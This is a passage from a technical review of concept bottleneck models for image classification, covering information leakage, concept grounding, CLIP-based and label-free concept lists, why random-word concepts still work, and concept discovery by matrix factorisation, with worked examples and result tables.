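Labelling each photograph individually did not solve the problem. Models trained on these labels predicted fewer attributes that were no longer present, but they detected even fewer of the new ones. Blue jays in real photographs have blue crowns however carefully they are labelled, so the species still predicts the colour very well. Alshami and colleagues repeated the test with six bottleneck models on a ResNet-50 backbone. These models detected between 28% and 34% of the new attributes and stopped predicting between 50% and 61% of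 the old ones.

### Forty concepts for 158 classes

Correct concept labels help only if the list of concepts includes those that separate the classes. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the example of a list without "scales", which leaves a model poorly equipped to recognise reptiles. A list is complete if a person who knows all the concept values would learn nothing more about the class from the picture. Espinosa Zarlenga considers incomplete lists normal, because labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept that a later task will need.

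PartImageNet, with 40 object parts for 158 classes, is an extreme example. The task is impossible because many classes share the same parts. For instance, a terrier and a beagle have the same values for "head", "foot" and "tail". The number of concepts is not the obstacle, since 40 yes-or-no values in principle allow about a trillion combinations.

Alshami and colleagues trained bottleneck models on this collection and on two others, all with the same type of backbone:

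| | PartImageNet | Pascal-Part | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three hard bottlenecks | 9–10% | 52–70% | 72–73% |
| Three soft bottlenecks | 71–75% | 80–83% | 70–74% |
| Standard network | 77% | 89% | 73% |

A classifier trained on PartImageNet's true yes-or-no concept labels, and therefore free of concept errors, reached only about 12% accuracy. The hard bottlenecks came close to that figure, as expected. An ordinary soft bottleneck reached 71% with the same forty concepts, 99% of which it predicted correctly.

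The extra accuracy cannot come from the concepts. A classifier that receives only the true concept labels c must predict the same class for all pictures with the same labels. Its accuracy is highest when it predicts the most common class for each combination of labels, so its accuracy is at most the average of max P(y | c) over all pictures, where P(y | c) is the share of class y among pictures with labels c.

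The soft values ĉ must carry information about the class that the forty names leave out, because a classifier reaches 71% accuracy with ĉ but only 12% with the true labels c. If ĉ contained no information about the class beyond c, P(y | ĉ) would be an average of the distributions P(y | c), with each combination c weighted by its probability given ĉ. The largest entry of an average cannot exceed the average of the largest entries, so a classifier that uses ĉ could not beat the best classifier that uses c. The 12% comes from one trained classifier and may be slightly below the true limit, but a small correction would not close a gap of 59 points.

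Continuous values can carry a lot of such information. Suppose the model gives "tail" a probability of 0.97 for beagles and 0.93 for terriers. Both values round to "present", which is correct, so the explanation shows a tail for both breeds. The class predictor can still use the difference to tell the breeds apart.

The gap almost vanishes on CUB, where hard bottlenecks do as well as the standard network. This is because the majority vote gives every species its own fixed row of labels, which makes the concept list complete by construction, whatever is visible in the images. CUB is the usual test for bottleneck models, so their published results come largely from a dataset where the problem of incomplete lists doesn't show up.

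The single-concept knee models in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* show the same surplus. A predictor given the true value of its one finding had a typical error of 0.59 to 0.80 grades, depending on the finding. Joint models, which had to estimate the finding from the x-ray, had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50. With independent training, the errors were 0.58 to 0.79, close to those with the true values.

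### Measuring leakage

To put a number on leakage, the information about the class that a bottleneck passes on beyond the named concepts, Parisini and Chakraborti (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, compare each predicted concept with its true label. Alshami and colleagues write the measure for concept i as

CTL_i = max(0, I(c_i, y)/H(y) − I(c_i*, y)/H(y))

and average it over all concepts. Here c_i is the predicted value, c_i* the true label and y the class. H(y) is the entropy of the class, the uncertainty about it before anyone looks at the picture, and I is mutual information, the amount by which a value reduces that uncertainty. Take four equally common birds, two of which have black wings. Identifying one of four equally likely birds takes two yes-or-no answers, so H(y) is 2 bits. The true label "black wings" rules out half of the birds and supplies 1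 bit, or half of the total. If the model gives each of the four birds a different value for "black wings", that single value identifies the bird and supplies both bits. The leakage is then 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

In tests by Alshami and colleagues, hard bottlenecks had almost no leakage by this measure. Soft bottlenecks had more, especially on PartImageNet and Pascal-Part, where the named parts convey less about the class. Parisini and Chakraborti report that their scores strongly predict how models respond to interventions. Their second score measures leakage between concepts, which occurs when, for example, a model's value for "black wings" tracks tail colour more closely than the true labels do. Both scores are only estimates when the values are continuous. The concept-to-label measure is also calculated for one concept at a time, so it can miss information that appears only when several values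 are combined.

Alshami and colleagues also deleted concepts from trained models, starting with the most important ones. On CUB, accuracy averaged over the deletion process was 7% to 9% for the hard models and 47% for the concept embedding model, which could evidently still identify many birds without its most important concepts. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because deleting a concept means setting it to zero. In a hard model, zero marks the property as absent even when the bird has it, whereas a zero vector may only mean that the information is missing.

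### Where the evidence for a concept lies

A label such as "black wings" records that a property is present but not where it is. During training, a model can therefore learn to predict the label just as well from other features that accompany the property. A concept is grounded if its score depends on the part of the image that shows the property.

Alshami and colleagues tested this on image datasets in which people had outlined the parts. They drew a heat map for each concept and calculated the share of the heat inside the outline. The share was about 40% for the hard models on CUB, about 16% on PartImageNet and about 5% on Pascal-Part, although the models predicted at least 95% of the concept labels correctly.

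These figures depend on how the heat maps are made. On CUB, the six models scored between 22% and 29% with one method and between 53% and 68% with another. The scores also depend on the size of the parts. Heat spread evenly over a picture would give a part that fills 5% of it a score of 5%, and Pascal-Part has many small parts. Still, no model scored above 10% on Pascal-Part with any of the three methods. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* reported similar results earlier. Its heat maps covered the entire bird for "wing pattern" and missed the leg for "leg colour", with both joint and independent training.

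### A bottleneck that training never enforces

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that leakage follows directly from the training loss. The concept loss rewards a model if each value is enough to predict its concept, but does not penalize any other information the value carries. In the worst case, a single value could encode the entire image and still satisfy the loss.

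Let z be the unbounded number that the model turns into the probability of "tail". For a picture with a tail, z = 4 gives a concept loss of 0.018 and z = 7 gives a loss of 0.001. Both losses are close to zero, so the model can use 4 for terriers and 7 for beagles with almost no effect on the concept loss.

The remedy of Almudévar and colleagues is a third loss that pulls each value towards a target set by the true label alone. With constant factors left out, the total loss for an image with yes-or-no concepts is

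L_Y + β Σ L_Cj + γ Σ (z_j − t_j)²

where t_j is 3 if concept j is present and −3 if it is absent, and β and γ are weights. The terrier's 4 now costs (4 − 3)² = 1 and the beagle's 7 costs (7 − 3)² = 16, so the model has a reason to give both the same value. The researchers also add random noise to each z during training, which blurs any small differences that remain.

To test the method, Almudévar and colleagues left useful properties off the list and measured how much a model's concept values revealed about them. In one set of simple artificial scenes, the values of an ordinary bottleneck removed 18% of the uncertainty about the omitted properties. With the largest γ, this fell to zero, and accuracy fell from 100% to 30%. They argue that such a loss of accuracy is not a defect, because it shows how well the model can do using only the listed concepts.

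The effect on photographs was much weaker. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the figure for omitted properties fell only from 18.5% to 17.6%, while accuracy dropped by about three points. On PartImageNet, Alshami and colleagues measured 72% accuracy for this design at γ = 0.3. That is six times the figure for the true labels, so the design still let through a great deal of other information.

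Espinosa Zarlenga argues that leakage does not always need to be fixed. If the concept list is incomplete, a model without leakage must be inaccurate, and few people would use it. Experiments on CUB with shortened concept lists support this, since independent bottlenecks, which leak less, lost more accuracy than other bottlenecks. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the model stays accurate and still responds properly to corrections, and proposes training models to predict the right class when all their concepts are replaced with true values.

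Whether this is good enough depends on what the concepts are for. A model with benign leakage may be enough for a doctor who wants to correct a finding and get a better grade. It is not enough for someone who asks why a model called a dog a beagle, because on PartImageNet the named parts can account for only a small fraction of the correct answers. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that an incomplete concept list prevents a full explanation but points out that this is equally true of models without leakage. Still, an accuracy of 10% from a hard bottleneck makes it obvious that the list is inadequate, while a soft bottleneck can hide the problem completely. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, got more than 85% accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes from linear bottlenecks whose "concepts" were random strings of letters.

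### When concept labels are worth their cost

Concept labels can work well under good conditions, as they did for the knee x-rays. When Koh and colleagues trained models on smaller parts of the collection, a sequential bottleneck with about 25% of the data performed as well as the standard network with all of it. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* reports a typical error of only 0.16 grades for a predictor given the true values of all ten findings, compared with 0.42 for the joint model, so most of the joint model's error came from reading the findings off the x-ray.

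The bottleneck needs fewer x-rays than a standard network but more human judgments. A standard network needs one grade for each x-ray. A bottleneck that needs a quarter as many x-rays, each with a grade and ten findings, requires 11/4 = 2.75 times as many judgments. If obtaining and grading an x-ray costs a, and labelling its ten findings costs b, the bottleneck is cheaper when (a + b)/4 < a, or b < 3a. This is plausible in medicine, where an extra image may require an invasive or expensive procedure, and a doctor already looking at an x-ray can record a few findings with little extra effort.

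Bird photographs are easy to obtain, and the joint bottleneck did little to reduce the number needed on CUB. It was slightly more accurate than the standard network when there were few photographs, but its advantage was much smaller than on the knee images.

### Marking the region as well

Better labels can also improve grounding. In *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026) train concepts on images in which people have marked the relevant regions. Their backbone produces a feature vector for each position in a 16 by 16 grid. Each concept's weights give every position a score, and the concept's value is the average of the 256 scores, so a user can see exactly how much each position contributed.

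Three additional losses use the marked regions. One requires the features in a marked wing to match the weights for "wing" better than the weights for any other concept. Another raises the scores inside the region and lowers them outside. The third uses two copies of the picture, one with the marked region disturbed and one with a different region of similar size disturbed, and trains the value for "wing" to fall more in the first. After training, the model needs only the picture.

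Yan and colleagues counted a concept as correctly located if a window of 90 by 90 pixels around the hottest point of its heat map touched the marked region. This test is lenient, but the conditions were the same for all the models. The new model located between 83% and 99.9% of concepts on six image collections, 8.6 to 42.2 percentage points more than the best of twelve other bottleneck models on each. It also did better than all twelve when only 5% of the training images had concept labels and marked regions.

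Removing the three losses reduced the share of correctly located concepts on CUB from 98.4% to 17.8%, while species accuracy changed from 85.9% to 86.2% and the scores for predicting the concepts hardly changed. A model can apparently classify birds and name their parts equally well whether or not it looks at those parts, so its designers would have no reason to suspect a problem from its accuracy. Marked regions correct where a model looks but don't add concepts to its list. Even with every region in PartImageNet marked, a model would have only forty named parts to distinguish 158 classes.

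## Replacing hand-made concepts with words from language models

PartImageNet has only forty named parts because people had to mark every part in the photographs. A language model can write thousands of phrases instead, and a vision-language model can score every photograph against each of them. The best-known model of this kind uses 4,505 concepts for ImageNet, needs no concept labels from people, and is nearly as accurate as an ordinary network. But such models are often almost as accurate when meaningless words replace the concepts, so their accuracy is not evidence that the words explain their predictions.

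### A direction for each concept

In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) start with a trained network and leave its backbone unchanged. They represent each concept as a direction in the space of feature vectors. For "stripes", they fit a linear classifier to separate 50 pairs of images with and without stripes. The vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped images, is called a concept activation vector. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* introduced these vectors.

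The score of an image for a concept is the length of its feature vector z along the concept vector v, in units of v:

score = (z · v) / (v · v)

If v is (2, 1), a photograph at (3, 4) scores 10/5 = 2, and one at (1, −2) scores 0. A sparse linear head then predicts the class from all the concept scores.

The example images can come from a different collection, so nobody has to label the task's own images. For skin cancer, Yuksekgonul and colleagues took eight concepts from another set of skin images. The resulting model ranked a malignant lesion above a benign one with a probability of 0.947, compared with 0.963 for the original network. This method works "without predefined concepts" only in a weak sense, because experts chose the eight concepts and somebody labelled examples of them.

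A text embedding can replace the example images. CLIP's text encoder turns the word "stripes" into a vector in the same space as its image vectors, and this vector serves as v. The method works only if the backbone is CLIP's image encoder, since the text vector has no meaning in the feature space of another network. Yuksekgonul and colleagues took their words from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts, such as the fact that cats have whiskers. On CIFAR-100, the original model reached 70.1% accuracy. A bottleneck with 170 concepts learned from images reached 52.0%, and one with 527 text concepts reached 60.0%. Yuksekgonul and colleagues warn that CLIP is less reliable for specialised terms such as "blue-whitish veil", a sign of melanoma.

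Another version adds a second linear head, which reads the feature vector directly and corrects the first head's errors. This raises accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 69.1%. The second head mostly changes predictions that were wrong when based on the concepts alone, so the part of the score that decides those predictions does not correspond to any named concept.

### Training a bottleneck to match CLIP

In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Das and colleagues (2023) made the approach work with any backbone. They first ask GPT-3, an early large language model, for three things about every class: the most important features for recognising it, the things most commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. The second question can produce concepts that describe the background, such as the sea for a gull.

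Oikarinen and colleagues then shorten the list by deleting long phrases, near-duplicates, and phrases that have low CLIP scores even with their best-matching training images. They also delete any phrase with a similarity above 0.85 to a class name, since "crow" would not explain why an image was classified as a crow.

CLIP then scores every training image x_i against every remaining phrase t_j. With E_I as its image encoder and E_T as its text encoder, the scores form a table:

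P_ij = E_I(x_i) · E_T(t_j)

The next step gives each phrase a weight vector w_j, which turns the backbone's feature vector z_i into a concept value q_ij = w_j · z_i. Training adjusts w_j until the values for phrase j rise and fall across the images in the same way as CLIP's scores. The measure of agreement is

sim_j = (q̄_j³ · P̄_j³) / (‖q̄_j³‖ ‖P̄_j³‖)

Here q̄_j and P̄_j are the lists of values and scores for phrase j over all images, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the cube applies to each entry separately. Cubing gives more weight to the images that match a phrase best. An image with 2 in both lists adds 64 to the dot product instead of 4, while an image with 0.5 in both adds 0.016 instead of 0.25. Oikarinen and colleagues drop every phrase whose agreement on held-out images is below 0.45.

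Finally, they fit a linear head to the concept values, with a penalty that leaves only 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class. The largest model took at most 20 hours on a single graphics processor. Its weights for ImageNet look sensible. For example, "citrus fruit" counts towards both orange and lemon, and "limes" only towards lemon.

These concepts are still predefined, but by a language model instead of a person. A concept value scores higher on the agreement measure when it follows CLIP's scores, even where those scores are wrong.

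### A map for each word

A label-free bottleneck gives one value per concept for the whole image. Benou and Riklin Raviv (2025), in *Show and Tell*, add a location with a model they call SALF-CBM. They rely on a quirk of CLIP: if someone draws a red circle on a photograph, CLIP's image vector describes mainly what is inside the circle. They draw circles at 49 positions in a 7 by 7 grid, one at a time, and compute the cosine similarity between each marked copy and each phrase:

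P[n, m, h, w] = cos(E_I(x_n with a circle at (h, w)), E_T(t_m))

This gives a coarse map of every concept in every training image. The bottleneck learns to reproduce these maps from the backbone's features at each position, without first averaging the features across positions. The model then averages each map into one value and applies a sparse head to these values. It needs the circles only for training, but training on a million photographs requires 49 million passes through CLIP.

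The maps did not reduce accuracy. All the models below use the same backbone for a given collection:

| | CUB | Places365 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 76.7% | 48.6% | 76.1% |
| Standard network, sparse head | 76.0% | 38.5% | 74.4% |
| Label-free bottleneck | 74.3% | 43.7% | 72.0% |
| SALF-CBM | 74.4% | 46.7% | 75.3% |

Post-hoc bottlenecks reach only about 59% accuracy on CUB, but comparing this figure across papers is unreliable because the reported baselines differ. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report 61.2% for their original network, while Oikarinen and colleagues report 76.7% for what they describe as the same backbone.

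A user can also correct a concept in one part of the image. In an example from Benou and Riklin Raviv, the model mistook a traffic light for a parking meter, and the maps showed mostly sign-related concepts where the lights were. Raising "a flashing light" and "the ability to change color" in that region corrected the prediction, although a still photograph cannot show the second.

Benou and Riklin Raviv tested the maps by using them to separate objects from their backgrounds. This labelled 76.9% of pixels correctly, compared with 73.0% for the best of six heat-map methods. However, the "concepts" in this test were the ImageNet classes themselves, so the result shows that the maps can locate a whole object, such as a goose, but doesn't show whether the map for "long neck" falls on the neck.

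### Why meaningless words work

Tapli and colleagues got more than 85% accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes using random strings as concepts, and similar results using words from an article on Roman law. They attribute this to the linear steps in these models. The concept values are W_c z and the class scores are W_f W_c z, where W_c and W_f are weight matrices. The two steps combine into one with weights W = W_f W_c, so the whole model is an ordinary linear head.

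The bird photograph at (3, 4) from the first section shows how the names become irrelevant. Its crow score was 1 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 4. Suppose a bottleneck has two concepts from the Roman-law list. "Jurisprudentes" adds the two features, giving 7, and "handle" subtracts the second from the first, giving −1. A head with weights 0.75 and 0.25 and the same bias gives the same crow score, 0.75 × 7 + 0.25 × (−1) − 1 = 4. The explanation would list "jurisprudentes" as the main evidence for a crow.

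The same trick works for any linear head if the bottleneck has at least as many independent concepts as there are features. Tapli and colleagues used 2,500 random strings with a ResNet-50 backbone, which produces 2,048 features. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) proves that fewer can be enough, because m random concepts allow exact reconstruction if the feature vectors vary in only m independent directions. On CIFAR-100, bottlenecks with random directions were about as accurate as post-hoc and label-free models with the same number of real concepts.

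A trained head can compensate for bad concepts, so Schmalwasser and colleagues also used a fixed one. They worked with simple drawings of objects that differ in shape, colour and texture, where the true concepts and the rule connecting them to the 36 classes are known. The fixed head applies this rule to the predicted concepts, and the last column of the table gives its accuracy. Guessing would give about 3%.

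| Source of the concept labels | Concepts correct | Trained head | True rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, images from the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Correct labels, unrelated abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Correct labels with 25% random noise | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3, used as a vision-language model | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector | 85% | 100% | 4% |

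The trained head is almost perfect in every row, so its accuracy can't be used to judge the concepts. The second row concerns post-hoc models, which often learn their concept vectors from a different collection of images than the one they classify. The vector for "striped" learned from abstract patterns can point in a different direction from the one learned from small striped squares. To estimate this risk without concept labels, Schmalwasser and colleagues train a classifier to tell the two collections apart. Concept errors were larger when the classifier did this more easily, with a correlation above 0.9.

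Random noise did little harm, because mistakes in both directions tend to cancel out. Let c̃ be the label used in training and c* the true one. Training settles where the average of (prediction − c̃) × z is zero. For the true labels, the corresponding average is then

average of (c̃ − c*) × z

If the labeling mistakes are unrelated to the features, the learned weights are also right for the true labels. But if a vision-language model labels an image "boat" whenever it contains water, its mistakes are correlated with the water features, and the bottleneck learns "water" under the name "boat".

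### How often the scores are wrong

On real photographs, *Clarity* compared CLIP's scores for the 312 CUB attributes with the labels of individual photographs. It measured the probability that a photograph with an attribute scores higher than one without it, where guessing gives 0.5. CLIP reached 0.54 with one encoder and 0.57 with a larger one. A linear predictor trained on human labels reached 0.88 and 0.86 from the same CLIP image vectors. The image vectors therefore contained the information about the attributes, but comparing them with a phrase such as "black wings" failed to extract it. CLIP did better on scenes, whose attributes are broader, reaching about 0.74.

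*Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) found a similar problem with the parts of everyday objects. In 40% to 50% of cases, images without a concept had a higher average CLIP score than images with it, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Other models can do much better, depending on the images. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) compared labels from several models with expert labels. On CUB, Grounding DINO found more than 90% of the concepts present (recall). LLaVa, a model that answers questions about images, found only about 66%, but 92% of the concepts it reported were correct (precision). On simple computer-generated shapes, the best model was CLIP, with barely 30% precision and recall.

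*Clarity* replaced the concept lists of post-hoc and label-free models with the CUB attributes, then checked whether the concepts each model used were present in the photograph. Only 10.9% were present for the post-hoc model and 16.9% for the label-free model, compared with 65.3% for a bottleneck trained on human labels. Errors this frequent make the explanations unreliable. Two example birds in *Clarity* have 9% to 10% of all the attributes, so the post-hoc model hardly did better than random choice. The post-hoc and label-free methods were designed for longer, automatically written lists, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

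In the same study, 50 people judged from a list of concepts alone whether a model had classified a photograph correctly. People trusted models more when more of the listed concepts were correct, with a correlation of 0.94. Trust was not significantly related to the models' accuracy.

### Object detectors, shorter lists and other repairs

*VLG-CBM* (2024) addresses both problems. It runs the detector Grounding DINO on the training images and counts a concept as present only if the detector finds a region that matches the phrase. This replaces a vague similarity with a yes-or-no label tied to a place in the image. The method also limits the number of effective concepts, which is the average number of concepts with a non-zero weight per class. Random directions can reconstruct a feature vector only in large numbers, so when a head uses five concepts per class, its accuracy depends much more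 on what those concepts mean.

*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) examined a model whose concept labels come from a detector that searches images for phrases written by a language model. It gave the concepts random names and still got correct predictions from just one or two of them. This happened because the detector searches a photograph of a crow only for the phrases that the language model wrote for crows. A nonsense phrase on the crow list can therefore be marked "present" only in photographs of crows, so it becomes another name for the class. Searching every image for every phrase removes this shortcut but requires many more searches.

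The detector also has to recognise the concepts. In the test with drawings, it missed most of them, probably because it had learned from natural photographs. Its 85% concept accuracy is misleading, because most concepts are absent from any one drawing, so "absent" is usually the right answer. Schmalwasser and colleagues propose ranking label sources by how strongly their errors correlate with the features. Grounding DINO was the best of the three by this measure but did worst under the true rule, so the size of the errors also matters.

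Tapli and colleagues prevent the two linear steps from merging by making the first one non-linear. Random words then lowered accuracy on the 100 ImageNet classes by about 25 points, from roughly 85%. This makes accuracy more informative, but meaningless words can hardly explain the predictions of a model that still gets about 60% right with them. The similarity between a photograph and a random string is still computed from the photograph, so it can help to separate the classes.

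They also propose checking the list before training. The check takes the 100 concepts with the highest scores for an image, turns the scores into probabilities with softmax and computes their entropy. The entropy is low if a few concepts stand out and close to its maximum of 4.61 if none do. For Places365, the average was 3.08 with sensible concepts and 4.57 with random strings. The gap was much smaller for CUB, where the average was 4.31 with the human-made attributes and 4.55 with random strings. The check can reject an irrelevant list, but a concept that stands out may still be wrong for the image.

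Another option is to bring back some human labels. *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) found that a CLIP-based bottleneck matched an ordinary classifier at predicting classes but was less accurate at predicting concepts. Nine labelled examples per class on CUB, and as few as eight on another dataset, raised its concept accuracy substantially. For a specialised task, this may take less work than finding out which of a vision-language model's errors are systematic.

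### Classifying from a caption

A fixed list also leaves out anything the language model did not generate from its input, which is usually just the class names. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir et al., 2026) replaces the list with free text. A model that can describe images writes five captions for each photograph, prompted to include colours, shapes, markings and similar details. A program then replaces class names and names of broader groups with a neutral phrase such as "the object". RoBERTa, a text model, learns to predict the class from the captions alone, and the final prediction averages its scores over all five.

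To find out which phrases matter, Cagliyan and colleagues erase a phrase from the caption and measure how far the score z_y of the class falls:

importance = max(0, z_y(caption) − z_y(caption without the phrase))

The method then groups similar phrases into a list of concepts for each class. This list comes from the captions after training and plays no part in the prediction, so the method has no predefined concepts in the strictest sense. People still influence the vocabulary through the prompt, and the captions can only include what the captioning model has learned to describe.

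The classifier reached 76.9% on CUB and 73.9% on ImageNet. The best bottlenecks of Tapli and colleagues, which use stronger backbones, reached 86.7% and 81.6%. On a collection of flowers, the classifier scored 84.2%, compared with 94.4% for label-free models. Some differences between flowers may be hard to put into words, or the small captioning model may have missed them.

Cagliyan and colleagues call the design free of leakage because the classifier never receives the image or its feature vector. This prevents leakage through the feature vector, but a caption can also carry unintended information. If the captioning model recognises a blue jay and adds "blue crown" because it associates the phrase with the species, when the image doesn't show one, the false description still helps the classifier. Deleting the words "blue jay" doesn't prevent this, and the experiments don't measure how often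 the captions are true.

To test interventions, Cagliyan and colleagues added the most important phrase of the correct class to each caption. Accuracy on the 20 most often misclassified CUB species rose from 41.7% to 55.5%, so the phrases do influence the prediction. However, they were added whether or not they described the bird in the photograph, so part of the gain comes from hinting at the correct class.

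### Removing a concept from the picture

A caption bottleneck is a new classifier and cannot explain an existing one. Russo, Giordano and colleagues (2026), in *OCCAM*, explain a finished classifier without looking inside it. For each image, a multimodal language model proposes concepts, such as "beak" and "feathers" for a macaw. A segmentation model marks the region that matches each concept, and an inpainting model fills the region with plausible background. The classifier then processes the edited image x̃_i, and the importance of concept i is the loss of confidence in the original prediction ŷ:

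s_i = f_ŷ(x) − f_ŷ(x̃_i)

If removing the beak lowers the classifier's confidence from 0.9 to 0.6, the beak has an importance of 0.3. OCCAM chooses concepts separately for each image, so it works "without predefined concepts" in the strictest sense. It measures a concept's importance by the change in the classifier's confidence, so it doesn't depend on CLIP's similarity scores as a label-free bottleneck does.

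The removals had large effects. With a ResNet-50, the most important concept in an image accounted on average for 94% of the confidence, compared with 84% for an earlier method that needs access to the network's internal features. In a test with CLIP as the classifier, removing one influential concept lowered accuracy from 69% to 23%, and removing three lowered it to 7%.

However, large effects are not always informative. In a summary for the macaw class, "parrot", "macaw" and "plumage" had very large effects, and "beak" and "eye" had very small ones. Removing a "macaw" from a photograph of a macaw removes the whole bird, so the drop in confidence is unsurprising. Unlike label-free models, OCCAM does not filter out class names. Russo and colleagues record the area of each region and, in the test with CLIP, correct for it when ranking the concepts.

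Removing concepts one at a time can also miss evidence that occurs twice. If a black wing and a black tail are each enough to identify a crow, removing either one changes little, and both appear unimportant. Colours and textures are harder still to remove on their own, because cutting out a black wing also removes its shape. Russo and colleagues checked that the edited images as a group remained statistically close to the originals, but an individual edit may still leave traces that affect the classifier.

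They also combine the results for many images into a database that links classes, images and concepts. This can reveal patterns that a single image would not. For example, all the vision-language classifiers they tested relied on hair for the volleyball class, and one also relied on "youth".

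## Discovering concepts in a trained network's features

A list of concepts written by a person or a language model describes what people associate with a class, which may differ from what a trained network has learned. Concept discovery therefore starts from the network's own feature vectors for many images and searches for recurring patterns that add up to them. This requires no list or concept labels, but someone still has to choose how many patterns to search for and work out what each one means.

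### Splitting feature vectors into parts

Suppose that a table A holds the feature vectors of a collection of images, with one row per image. Concept discovery approximates it by the product of two other tables:

A ≈ U Cᵀ

Each column of C represents a concept as a direction in the space of feature vectors, and the columns together form a dictionary. Each row of U records how much of each concept one image contains. Dictionary learning finds the U and C that minimize the squared differences between A and U Cᵀ.

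With two features and two concepts, whose directions are (1, 2) and (1, 0), three photographs might break down like this:

| Photograph | Features | Amount of (1, 2) | Amount of (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 4) | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | (1, 2) | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | (2, 0) | 0 | 2 |

The first row, for example, means that 2 × (1, 2) + 1 × (1, 0) = (3, 4). If the first direction responds to black wings and the second to water, photograph 1 shows a black-winged bird near water, photograph 2 shows such a bird without water, and photograph 3 shows only water. The calculation produces only directions and amounts, so the labels "black wings" and "water" have to come from another source.

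### One problem with different constraints

*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) showed that the main discovery methods all solve this problem and differ only in the constraints they put on U and C.

K-means clustering allows each image exactly one concept, in an amount of 1, so it replaces every feature vector with the average of its cluster. With two clusters, the best solution here puts photograph 1 in its own cluster and groups photographs 2 and 3, whose average is (1.5, 1). K-means therefore assigns photographs 2 and 3 the same concept, even though they have none in common in the table above.

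Principal component analysis requires the directions to be at right angles. It has the smallest error for a given number of concepts, but its amounts can be negative. For example, it describes photograph 2 as the average photograph, (2, 2), minus 0.29 of one direction and minus 0.96 of another, and a negative amount of a property is hard to picture. It also looks for what varies between images, so it can miss dog heads if every picture in a set of dog pictures shows one.

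Non-negative matrix factorisation allows no negative numbers in U or C, so concepts can add up but not cancel out. This suits a picture made of parts. The directions (1, 2) and (1, 0) meet the constraint. In a sparse autoencoder, a small network computes the amounts from the feature vector, and only a few of them can be nonzero. Its dictionary can contain many more concepts than there are features.

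Fel and colleagues compared the first three methods on a ResNet-50 and ten ImageNet classes. Instability measures how much the concepts change when the method uses a different part of the data.

| Method | Relative error | Amounts equal to zero | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 0.66 | 95% | 0.08 |
| Principal components | 0.54 | 0% | 0.38 |
| Non-negative factorisation | 0.57 | 44% | 0.14 |

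Non-negative factorisation is nearly as accurate as principal component analysis and much more stable, but its reconstruction still loses more than half of each feature vector by this measure of error.

A good fit also doesn't show that the concepts are the right ones. The original features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), also reproduce all three photographs exactly. They need five non-zero amounts instead of four, so the first dictionary is better if we prefer few concepts per image. But if we add a third direction, (3, 4), to the first dictionary, each photograph needs only one amount, and the black-winged bird near water becomes its own concept instead of a combination of two.

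In *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) describe the same problem in real sparse autoencoders, where small changes in sparsity, dictionary size or training can produce very different concepts with similar errors. They propose checking a dictionary against the concept directions of a bottleneck model trained on human labels. Adding a few discovered directions in non-negative amounts should closely approximate each human one. For example, if the discovered directions are (1, 2) and (1, 0), a human concept at (2, 2) passes because it is their sum, but one at (0, 1) fails because it requires subtracting half of the second direction from half of the first.

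Rocchi and colleagues consider this only a partial check. Human labels cover a small part of what a network may have learned, so a discovered direction that matches no label can still be real. But there is good reason to doubt a dictionary that recovers none of the expected concepts.

### A classifier built on discovered concepts

Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, use non-negative factorisation to turn a trained network into a concept bottleneck model. For ImageNet, they extract 3,000 directions, three for each class. They then replace the amounts in U with the cosine similarity s_j between each image's feature vector and each direction.

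This creates a difficulty that the example shows. Photograph 2 contains none of the second concept, but its similarity to that direction is still 0.45. With thousands of concepts, almost none has a similarity of exactly zero, so nearly all of them affect the score of some class. A gate therefore subtracts an offset o_j, learned separately for each concept, and sets negative results to zero:

g_j = max(0, s_j − o_j)

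With an offset of 0.5 for the second concept, photograph 2 gets a value of 0, and photograph 1, whose similarity is 0.6, gets 0.1. A linear head computes the class scores from these values. Training penalises both large gate values and large weights, so that few concepts pass the gate and each class uses few of them. It also uses dropout, which switches off concepts at random, because early versions relied too heavily on a single concept.

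The journal version adds a simpler gate that keeps only the k highest values for each image. Its results below are for a newer ResNet-50 on ImageNet and smaller networks on the other two collections. The last column shows how many concepts affect at least one class score for an average ImageNet photograph.

| | ImageNet | CUB | Places365 | Active concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 80.9% | 76.7% | 53.7% | |
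| Label-free bottleneck | 78.1% | 74.4% | 50.7% | 4,238 of 4,521 |
| VLG-CBM | 78.8% | 75.4% | 51.7% | 3,019 of 4,300 |
| Discovered concepts, no gate | 79.8% | 75.2% | 52.4% | 3,000 of 3,000 |
| Gate with learned offsets | 79.1% | 74.6% | 50.9% | 48 of 3,000 |
| Gate for the highest values | 79.3% | 75.0% | 51.2% | 42 of 3,000 |

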